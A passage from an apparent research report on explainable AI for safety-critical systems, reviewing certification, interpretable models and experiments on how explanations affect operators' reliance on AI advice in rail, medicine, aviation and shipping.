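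Testing by cells also assumes that the detector treats all the pictures in a cell alike. One of the experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues called this the "uniformity hypothesis" and pointed out that learned models undermine it. A programmer can often justify the grouping for conventional software from the code, but a detector's cell may contain both old and new ballast, and an average over the cell hides any difference in how the detector treats them. Explanations can sometimes show that a cell needs splitting, but they can't confirm that every cell is uniform.

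Monitoring fills only part of the gap, because a monitor may not raise an alert when the system misses a hazard with high confidence. Service records can reveal these misses later, which helps protect future passengers and track workers, but by then a train may already have hit a worker.

Testing and monitoring can therefore be enough for approval without explanations if the function is narrow and its conditions are few and well known. For an open railway line, it would be unwise to leave out explanations, because they can help find missing conditions with little effort. But neither point justifies letting a supplier submit explanations in exchange for fewer tests.

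### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues for interpretable models over black boxes, whether or not the black boxes come with explanations. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be equivalent to it and could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes that black boxes are generally more accurate. A few rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used by US courts.

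Some of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed also preferred simple, interpretable models wherever possible, and some considered AI inappropriate for any high-risk use. Industry may be moving slightly in this direction. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants to return to approaches based on explicit knowledge.

The argument works best where the inputs already have a meaning. In the collision avoidance system PYCASX, for example, an engineer can look up any entry in the advisory tables that its networks compress. If a future aircraft computer can store the full tables, there is little reason to replace them with a learned model and then try to explain it.

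It is much weaker for camera pictures, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with examples it learned in training and bases its decision on the resemblance. The train's detector might report that an orange shape resembles a vest in a stored picture. But the network measures resemblance with learned features that people can't read, and it may match two patches by texture where a person would compare their shapes.

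Engineers can still apply the argument to parts of the function. On the train, a learned model might only find objects in the image, while a short set of readable rules decides when to brake. Lidar could detect anything solid between the rails, using geometry instead of learned categories. A certifier could then check the rules and the geometry by conventional means. The learned model would remain a black box, but detecting a person would no longer depend on it alone, provided that the lidar's range is at least the stopping distance.

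## Controlled experiments on explanations and reliance

Experiments can test whether explanations help operators judge a system's decisions, which is EASA's standard for whether an explanation is relevant to them. In dozens of experiments, mostly with members of the public, researchers have given one group advice from a learned model, given another group the same advice with explanations, and compared the groups' decisions. On average, the explanations improve decisions very slightly. Several experiments suggest that the gain is so small because people given explanations accept more of the advice but are no better at noticing when it is wrong.

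### Trust, agreement, reliance and accuracy

Suppose the supervisor of the invented train gets advice on whether it may move again after a stop. Over 100 stops, the advice is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Researchers could ask her to rate her trust in the system, count how often she agrees with it, compare how she responds to right and wrong advice, or count her correct decisions. These measures can differ greatly, as some invented results show.

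| Measure | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Agreement with the advice | 72% | 84% |
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Decision accuracy | 76% | 76% |

With the explanations, the supervisor accepts six more pieces of right advice and six more pieces of wrong advice (14 instead of 8), so her accuracy doesn't change. A manufacturer that asked only about trust would consider the explanations a success. The problem appears only when right and wrong advice are counted separately, and both counts are needed to describe appropriate reliance.

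In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, a state of mind, from overreliance, a behaviour. Overreliance doesn't depend only on trust, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a supervisor with three other trains waiting may accept advice she doubts.

People can also trust the wrong explanation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants judged from pictures of meals whether the fat content exceeded a certain level. Explanations that showed similar examples made it easier to spot the AI's mistakes, but participants preferred and trusted explanations that stated a rule, so a company that chose a display by asking users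 which one they trusted would have picked the one that made mistakes harder to spot.

Agreement is also misleading because people can agree with advice that did not influence them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, tutors who saw only its verdict also answered wrongly 66% of the time, and the other participants 76%. Without any advice, the error rates on such questions were 52% for tutors and 54% for the others, so most of the errors that look like overreliance would have happened anyway.

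Researchers can separate influence from coincidence by recording a decision before the advice appears and another one afterwards. This gives two rates:

relative AI reliance = changes to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right,

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten used the first rate, nine used the second, and 16 reported accuracy. The review excluded many other studies because they measured only accuracy, agreement or how often people changed their minds.

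### What the meta-analyses found

An experiment on explanations needs a group that receives advice without them, so that the benefit of the advice is not attributed to the explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making? (2020)* compared people who had no AI predictions, predictions alone, or predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations brought no further improvement.

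Schemmer and colleagues combined results from nine articles. All the experiments involved classification, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake, and each participant worked under only one condition. They measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. People with advice and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.59 standard deviations. But they outperformed people with advice alone by only 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the data are consistent with explanations causing a small harm or a modest benefit.

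That second result comes from 11 comparisons with 999 observations. One experiment had only nine people for each kind of explanation, and two comparisons tested confidence ratings, which not everyone would call explanations. The results also varied a great deal. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in another study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74.

A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers three times as many articles. Haag found that adding explanations to advice improved task performance by 0.09 standard deviations over advice alone, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The effect is statistically significant but very small. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, as it did in a 2026 experiment on used-car prices, the gain is about one percentage point.

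Even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear methods of assigning people to groups. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the average to 0.07, and the interval then included zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so a designer whose heat maps don't help the supervisor has little reason to expect counterfactuals to help more.

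Both meta-analyses compare accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. An average effect near zero could therefore hide a change like the one in the supervisor's invented results, where harmless mistakes become rarer and dangerous ones more common.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked the broader question of whether people and AI together do better than whichever of them is better alone. If the supervisor alone is right 70% of the time and the system alone 80%, the two together have to exceed 80%. Across 106 experiments, the combinations fell short of this standard by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. MIT Sloan also lists content creation as a promising use, but supervising a train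 doesn't involve creating content.

*AutoAnalysis (2026)*, a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, estimates the shortfall at 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52), in the same direction as the earlier result. The agents find the papers, extract the numbers and combine them with minimal human involvement, so independent researchers should check a sample of the extracted numbers before anyone relies on the exact figure.

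These two syntheses concern AI assistance in general, not explanations. They matter for the train because a railroad might give a supervisor the final decision, believing that two judges are safer than one. On average, a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, and a gain of one percentage point from explanations will rarely make up the difference.

### An experiment with used cars

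A railway display could also show the supervisor what each sensor concluded. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this kind of display, with and without explanations, on the more familiar task of judging used-car prices. They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria through the online platform Prolific. All had some experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none worked as dealers or appraisers. Each participant saw 16 advertisements with photographs, technical details and a price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers.

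The language model GPT-5.1 judged each car three times: from the photographs, from the technical details, and from both together. The third judgement served as the advice. Half the participants saw only this advice, and the others also saw the two partial judgements. Within each half, some received written explanations and some didn't, which made four groups of 60. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time, whether or not the partial judgements agreed.

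| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice and partial judgements | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Advice, partial judgements and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Averaged over both kinds of display, explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. This effect is much larger than the average in the meta-analyses, but it only just passed the significance test that Mishra and colleagues had preregistered.

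Participants made the most correct decisions with the richest display. However, the advice was right 75% of the time, and a participant who accepted all of it without looking at the cars would have beaten the average in all four groups. The explanations helped by leading people to accept the advice more often. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that participants could tell right advice from wrong advice any better.

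The partial judgements had a clearer harmful effect. When the photographs and the technical details led to the same conclusion, showing this agreement raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The advice was equally accurate with or without agreement, so the agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right. Showing a conflict between the two judgements changed almost nothing.

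This result is a reason for caution about showing messages such as "camera and lidar agree" on the train. In the experiment, the agreeing judgements came from the same language model and could share its errors, just as redundant detectors can make the same errors. A supervisor who sees that two sensors agree may take this for independent confirmation.

The experiment has limits that matter for safety. Participants received a fixed payment, lost nothing if they were wrong and never learned whether they had been right. A car buyer at home is also a poor substitute for a trained operator. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices, so experiments with clinicians, air traffic controllers and ship navigators are also needed.

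### When the costs of errors differ

In the used-car experiment, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice counted as equally serious mistakes. They rarely are in a safety-critical system. Suppose that accepting wrong advice costs k times as much as rejecting right advice, and that the advice is right with probability p. Explanations reduce the expected cost if

p × (0.746 − 0.699) > (1 − p) × k × (0.400 − 0.377).

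The left side is the saving from accepting more right advice, and the right side is the cost of accepting more wrong advice. The two sides are equal when

p = 0.023k / (0.047 + 0.023k).

With k = 10, this gives 0.23/0.277, or about 83%. If the advice is right less often than that, the explanations do more harm than good.

At the experiment's accuracy of 75%, explanations would lead people to reject right advice about 35 fewer times per 1,000 decisions and accept wrong advice about 6 more times, a net gain of about 29 correct decisions. But if accepting wrong advice does ten units of harm and rejecting right advice does one, the explanations would add nearly 60 units of harm and prevent only 35, leaving the railroad worse off despite the higher accuracy.

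The break-even point depends heavily on the cost ratio:

| Cost of accepting wrong advice, relative to rejecting right advice | Explanations break even when the advice is right |
|---|---|
| Equal | 33% of the time |
| 10 times | 83% |
| 100 times | 98% |

These percentages illustrate how harm can arise and are not a forecast, because the fall from 40.0% to 37.7% is very uncertain. The experiment's confidence interval extends from a fall to roughly 31% to a rise to roughly 44%. If the figure fell to 31%, the break-even point for a cost ratio of ten would be about 95%, whereas if it rose to 44%, explanations would help at any accuracy. The calculation also assumes that people would treat more accurate advice in the same way, although they might well accept more of it.

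A much larger experiment could settle the matter. Each side of the comparison had about 480 decisions with wrong advice, spread over only 16 cars. An 80% chance of detecting a fall of 2.3 percentage points would require about 7,000 per side, even if every decision were treated as independent. Experiments of the usual size can show that people accept more advice, but they are too small to rule out a modest increase in overreliance, which is what a safety engineer most needs to know about.

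How much worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice also depends on what the advice is. If the train's system advises the supervisor to move on, accepting wrong advice could kill someone, while rejecting right advice delays a few passengers. The first error is far more than ten times as bad as the second, so a persuasive explanation is dangerous unless the advice is almost always right. If the system advises her to keep the train where it is, rejecting right advice is the worse error, so it is safer for her to accept the advice more often. A railroad could therefore explain every recommendation to wait and require an independent check of every recommendation to move.

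### Making advice cheaper to check

Explanations can help people check advice as well as persuade them to accept it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this account, an explanation does little to reduce overreliance unless it makes checking easier.

A simple version of the account says that checking is worthwhile if

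chance that the advice is wrong × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking.

Suppose the supervisor thinks the advice is wrong one time in 20 and would spend ten minutes to prevent a mistake. A check is then worth 600/20 = 30 seconds of her time. She will probably accept the advice without checking if she has to replay 40 seconds of video, but she will probably look if the display shows an enlarged picture of the object that takes three seconds to examine. A heat map of the detector's attributions does not shorten the check, because she would still have to work out for herself whether the object is a person.

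The value of catching a mistake also affects reliance. Raees and Papangelis contrast judging the mood of a tweet with avoiding an unprofessional email to one's boss, where people rely less on wrong advice because a mistake would have worse consequences for them. This suggests that low-stakes experiments may exaggerate overreliance among operators who know that lives are at risk. But a supervisor who has seen 500 false alarms may come to think she is very unlikely to catch a real error, and the account predicts that she will then stop checking.

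Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment fits the account, although they did not design it as a test. Participants took longer to answer a question when AI advice came with a written explanation (10 to 12 seconds) than when they worked without AI (about 7 seconds). The explanation increased overreliance. It also led participants to reject correct advice less often, and accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting the relevant words in the text did not increase overreliance, but participants took as long as with the written explanation and their accuracy did not improve.

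Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking much easier. They asked 208 people to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on factual claims like those fact-checking websites investigate. For each of eight claims, participants could click to open the two documents on which the verdict was based. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Those with written explanations opened the documents less often, but went back to them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

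This supports the idea that people will check advice if they can do so easily. It doesn't show that easy checking reduces overreliance, because the experiment had no group without access to the documents. The task also encouraged scrutiny, because participants had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Warren and colleagues had originally asked whether the claim was true or false, but they changed the question because people in early trials read the documents and ignored the AI.

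In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, answers that listed their sources led to less overreliance, yet participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The sources may have helped mainly because they looked credible. If so, they would offer little protection when a system attaches credible-looking sources to wrong answers.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed to improve judgement because they described how the system had reached its advice but provided no new evidence about the car. The same distinction applies to the train's message that camera 2 is unreliable. If the supervisor can open the picture from camera 2 with one click, she can see the glare for herself. Without the picture, she has to take the message on trust.

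### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also make people commit to their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied this approach under the name "cognitive forcing". According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, it reduced overreliance but required more effort.

People who answer before seeing the advice have something to compare it with. If the supervisor has looked at the picture and noticed someone beside the fence, the message "track clear" contradicts what she saw, and she has a reason to look again. If she reads the message first, she may look at the picture only to confirm it. The drawback is that people may defend an answer they have already given when they are wrong and the system is right. An experiment should therefore report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

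Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, and explanations based on examples or individual features among those that had no effect. The result for cognitive forcing is encouraging, but they cite only one study for it, so designers shouldn't treat it as settled.

In 20 of the 22 studies in their review, participants made a decision before they saw the advice, because researchers need that first answer to measure the advice's influence. Such experiments can measure the effect of explanations shown after a first decision, but not the effect of deciding first. Most real displays show their advice immediately, so overreliance on them could be worse than these experiments suggest.

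The used-car experiment showed participants the advice immediately. They had to spend at least 20 seconds on each advertisement but didn't have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and they accepted about 60% of the wrong advice. A compulsory wait is easy to add to a display, but evidently people may still often rely too much on the advice with one in place.

Deciding before seeing the system's advice would suit the train's supervisor because the train is already standing still. She could look at the unmarked picture, record whether the track looks clear, and only then receive the advice with an enlarged view of the object. If this took ten extra seconds at each stop, a shift with 20 stops would lose a little over three minutes. The procedure would not help when the detector misses a person, because the train doesn't stop and the supervisor isn't asked to decide.

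## Simulator and clinical experiments with professionals

Most experiments on reliance use members of the public. A trained supervisor might catch more bad advice and get more use out of an explanation, because she knows what a clear railway line looks like. Experiments with doctors, air traffic controllers, pilots and ship navigators support the first of these ideas more than the second. Intensive care doctors stopped most of the dangerous recommendations, but nobody has shown that explanations were the reason. The evidence is somewhat better for displays of what a system has detected and plans to do, although they take time to read and made one group of pilots busier.

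### Biased models in hospital diagnosis

The clearest test comes from hospital medicine, because it included deliberately bad advice and a group that saw no explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The main outcome was the share of correct diagnoses for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

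The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, and each worked through nine cases. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. The explanations were image-based, like the heat maps for the train's detector.

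Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points compared with working unaided when they used the standard model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they used the biased model without explanations. Adding explanations to the biased model improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant and, even if real, would offset only about a fifth of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

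These figures also give a rough idea of how much bias would cancel the benefit of the system. If clinicians with explanations gain 4.4 points on sound predictions and lose about 9 on biased ones, the two balance when

b = 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.0) ≈ 33%

of predictions are biased. A model with an undetected fault that affects a third of patients would therefore leave clinicians no better off than without it, explanations included. (This assumes that they would react to each kind of prediction as they did in the experiment.)

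Explanations should help when a model is biased, because a clinician could notice that the model relies on something unrelated to the disease. But this is harder to notice for a clinician, who has one patient and one picture, than for the engineers in the ballast example, who had 400 cases and could take new photographs.

The experiment used written cases, so clinicians could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. Doing either might have shown them that a prediction was wrong, whether or not it came with an explanation.

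### Drug doses in intensive care

Many treatment decisions, unlike diagnoses, have no agreed right answer. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, but the best dose for a particular patient is unknown. Researchers at Imperial College London have therefore measured how much AI advice changes doctors' prescriptions and whether doctors stop clearly dangerous advice from being carried out.

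In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each on a computer. For some patients the doctors saw only the case. For others they also saw what colleagues had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI system, or that dose with a list of the inputs that most influenced it. The researchers had in mind AI Clinician, a system that learned from the records of 17,083 patients.

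| Extra information | Average shift in fluid dose | Average shift in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 ml per hour | 0.04 micrograms per kg per minute |
| AI dose | 90 ml per hour | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 ml per hour | 0.05 |

AI advice changed prescriptions significantly compared with those of doctors who saw only the case, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case regardless of what they were shown. The experiment included no advice known to be wrong, so it measured how much the advice influenced doctors but could not show whether that influence was safe.

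Several doctors commented that the inputs listed in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor at the bedside can't tell whether such an explanation means that the model is wrong, that it has found a pattern doctors don't know about, or that the explanation is unfaithful. The doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the explained advice.

The group's next experiment came closer to real work. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients, and each case ran as follows:

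1. The physician examined the patient and the records, prescribed both drugs, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
2. A screen showed the AI recommendation together with four explanations.
3. The physician prescribed again.
4. The physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The four explanations were the advantage of the recommended dose over the alternatives, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples. The researchers invented all the recommendations and gave each physician four safe ones and two dangerous ones, which prescribed far too much or too little of a drug. The physicians had no time limit.

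The physicians stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts clinicians who asked for a senior opinion. Of the 76 dangerous recommendations, the physicians let about 13 through on their own judgement. That number falls to about 6 if every senior colleague they asked would have refused the recommendation.

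This result is much better than that of the used-car experiment, where participants accepted about 60% of the wrong advice. But wrong advice was easier to catch in this task because the wrong doses were extreme, a third of all recommendations were dangerous, and the physicians had chosen their own dose first and could take as long as they liked. A wrong dose only slightly outside the usual range would be harder to catch.

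Dangerous advice should also be far rarer in service. If it made up 1% of recommendations and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 dangerous and 287 safe recommendations in every 1,000. That is some 35 unneeded stops for each needed one. (Some of the stops may have been reasonable, since a safe dose is not necessarily the best one.)

### Where the doctors looked

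Every physician in the simulation saw explanations, so the 83% doesn't measure whether the explanations helped. Eye tracking provides indirect evidence. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor et al., 2024) analyses data from the 19 physicians whose tracking glasses worked. If physicians use explanations to find out what is wrong with a recommendation, they should look at the explanations more when the recommendation is dangerous.

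The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was dangerous, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for dangerous advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few physicians to detect a real difference here, so the result is only weak evidence that the physicians didn't use the explanations. Looking is also an imperfect sign of use, because a physician may take in a number at a glance and act on it.

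The physicians also did not return to the chart or the monitor more often after seeing dangerous advice. The simplest account is that they compared the recommended dose with the one they had just prescribed and saw a large difference. If so, prescribing before they saw the advice protected them, and they did not need an explanation. An experiment could test this by showing half of the physicians the advice before they prescribe.

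The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of the four types did not match how much they looked at each one.

Colleagues also influenced the physicians' decisions. In one dangerous case per physician, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to persuade them to accept the advice. Two of the 38 physicians gave in, both junior. But junior physicians also asked for a senior opinion far more often than senior ones did (70% against 28%), and those requests account for the rise from 83% to 92%. A railroad could copy this safeguard by keeping a second supervisor on call, which requires no explanation method.

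Even with a comparison group that received no explanations, the experiment could have reliably detected only a very large difference. With 38 dangerous recommendations in each half, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if, for instance, physicians let through 17% of dangerous advice with explanations and 45% without them.

### Controllers and advice in their own style

When two aircraft are on course to come closer than the minimum allowed distance, an air traffic controller changes the heading or altitude of at least one of them, and there are usually several safe ways to do this. The European project MAHALO tested whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions, and whether explaining the advice helps.

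In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. Each controller worked through two traffic scenarios nine times each, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three displays.

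The advice followed the controller's own habits, the habits of the whole group, or an algorithm that optimised separation and flight path without regard to anyone's preferences. The project had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so the researchers based the personal advice on patterns in that controller's earlier solutions. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third also stated in words the advice and the intended distance between the aircraft.

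Matching the controller's style had inconsistent effects. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice in their own style. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed least with the optimised advice. This is partly because most controllers solved the same conflict differently on different occasions, so few had a stable style to match. The optimised advice also aimed for 6.6 to 7.7 nautical miles of separation in Italy but more than 10 in Sweden.

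On its own, the display made no significant difference to acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload or response time. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they had more information. Westin and colleagues explain that the fuller displays let controllers see the intended separation and compare it with the one they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose habits were close to the optimised advice typically left its separation unchanged, while the others changed it by 2.6 nautical miles.

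This trend is the opposite of the one in the used-car experiment, where explanations made people accept more advice. The difference is probably because an intended separation is a fact about the plan that a controller can judge by professional standards, whereas a written reason for a price is mainly an argument for accepting it. The lower agreement is not a failure, since Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if they then reject it.

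MAHALO can't show whether the information would have prevented an accident. The researchers varied the style of the advice but did not plant unsafe advice for controllers to catch. Time pressure was also mild, because the agent did the routine work and the simulator paused while controllers gave ratings.

A smaller study, *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), examined 11 operational goals to learn when controllers want explanations. It found a clear need when controllers have to document a decision or write a report. They were less likely to want an explanation when the advice matched their own approach. Skipping it saves time, but if the controller and the system make the same mistake, their agreement removes the reason to look further. The demand for documentation suggests a use after the event, which is closer to EASA's objectives for investigators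 than to those for operators.

### Pilots with four things to do at once

The controllers handled one conflict at a time, but pilots often have several tasks competing for their attention, and an explanation then gives them one more thing to read. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) reports an experiment on this problem with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

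The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer. They answered warning lights within five seconds, followed radio instructions, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. An automated assistant estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate went too high, the assistant offered to take over one of the tasks or took it over without asking. Each aviator worked both with a display that showed the assistant's state and reasons and with one that did not.

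Vogl and colleagues expected the more informative display to reduce workload because aviators would not have to work out what the machine was doing. Instead, workload rose, and the effect was large (p = 0.002). With the less informative display, the aviators also understood the situation better and were better at anticipating what would happen next. Their trust depended mainly on whether the assistant asked before taking over, and showing the reasons did not increase it significantly.

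Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the information by default and letting pilots call it up. This is sensible when pilots are busiest, but the experiment supports it only for one display in a simple computer task that loosely resembles a cockpit. It measured workload, awareness and trust, so it does not show whether pilots without the information would catch a serious mistake by the assistant. The assistant also followed fixed thresholds. Explaining a learned model would probably take more words, and the reasons would be less certain.

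If three trains brake within a minute, the supervisor of the invented train is in much the same situation as the aviators.

### Ship navigators and plant operators

Navigators at sea have more time to read, at least until another vessel is close. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. They used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four displays that showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

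The main outcome was situation awareness, which means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. When the system disclosed more, navigators had better situation awareness and no higher workload. Complex traffic made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but more disclosure cancelled this effect. However, navigators took longer to grasp what the system had decided and planned when the display also included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to be careful with such displays in time-critical uses.

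What the display shows probably matters more than how much it shows. van de Merwe (2023) arranges the information in four layers: the objects the system has detected, its assessment of the risks, its planned actions and how it is carrying them out. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis behind the experiment, bases these layers on navigators' work. It describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what they need to know to avoid a collision, then developing the screens in workshops with five others. Unlike an attribution, which follows the calculations inside a model, the display therefore follows the navigator's task.

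The experiment measured whether navigators understood the system, not whether they would have stopped it from making a dangerous turn. Better understanding should help them intervene, but the ICU physicians caught most dangerous doses and showed no sign of having studied the reasons, so the two don't necessarily go together.

Earlier experiments had similar results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 studies in safety-critical fields and examines the same outcomes. In his summary, van de Merwe describes a promising effect of transparency on performance, without added workload, when people supervise a system or respond to its proposals. The later result with Army aviators, who were doing other jobs at the same time, is an exception.

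Industrial plants provide another exception. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant operation. In the first two, showing what automation was doing to individual components improved human performance. In the third, where automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, the benefit did not recur. The paper warns designers against assuming that transparency that works for a component also works for an automated agent.

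The same distinction applies on the train. The message "Camera 2 unreliable" describes one component, and the supervisor can understand it without knowing how the rest of the system works. The decision to let a train proceed after a stop combines the detector, the cameras, the speed and the braking rules, so a display that explains the whole decision has to convey much more. The plant experiments give less reason to expect that such a display will help.

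### Explaining the model and showing the system

Some of the information displayed to these professionals explained why a learned model produced its output, and some showed the state, plans or limits of the system around it. Researchers often call both kinds "transparency". *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) divides what an automated agent can disclose into three levels: its current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projection of future outcomes. A feature attribution covers only part of the second level.

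| What the professionals saw | What it describes | Equivalent on the train | Could a system model supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that mattered most to a drug dose | The learned model | Heat map of the "person" score | No |
| Training cases that influenced the dose | The learned model and its data | Pictures of people beside similar signal posts | No |
| Intended distance between two aircraft | The plan | Speed to which the train will slow | Yes, if it includes the control rules |
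| Objects that a ship's system has detected | The current state | Boxes around people and vehicles | Only with live data from the detector |
| Why automation took over a task | The state and a rule | "Slowing because camera 2 is unreliable" | Yes, with live data |

The experiments provide only weak evidence for favouring information about state and plans over model explanations. Model explanations did not significantly reduce the damage from biased diagnostic predictions or increase the influence of AI-recommended doses. Information about state and plans helped navigators understand their system and may have helped controllers notice when advice did not suit them. However, it also made Army aviators busier and did not help operators supervise automated procedures.

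However, it would be unfair to compare these experiments directly. The diagnostic experiment gave clinicians wrong predictions and counted their errors, which is a harder test for any display than asking people what they understood, as the ship experiment did with navigators. Nobody knows how the ship display would have done if the system had planned a dangerous turn, or how heat maps would have done if the researchers had only asked clinicians whether they understood the model.

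There is still reason to think the difference is real, because people can check information about a system's state and plans against what they know or can see. A controller knows how much separation is enough, and a navigator can look out of the window or at the radar to see whether the system has missed a vessel. Few people know which pixels or blood values a sound model should rely on, so most have no standard for judging an attribution.

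The two kinds of information also have different uses. The supervisor can't get a safe speed from a heat map, or find out from a system model whether the box on the screen surrounds a person or a bush.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared how much wrong advice professionals accepted when the same advice came with an explanation built from a system model and when it came with a feature attribution. It therefore remains a reasonable hypothesis that system-model explanations help operators more.

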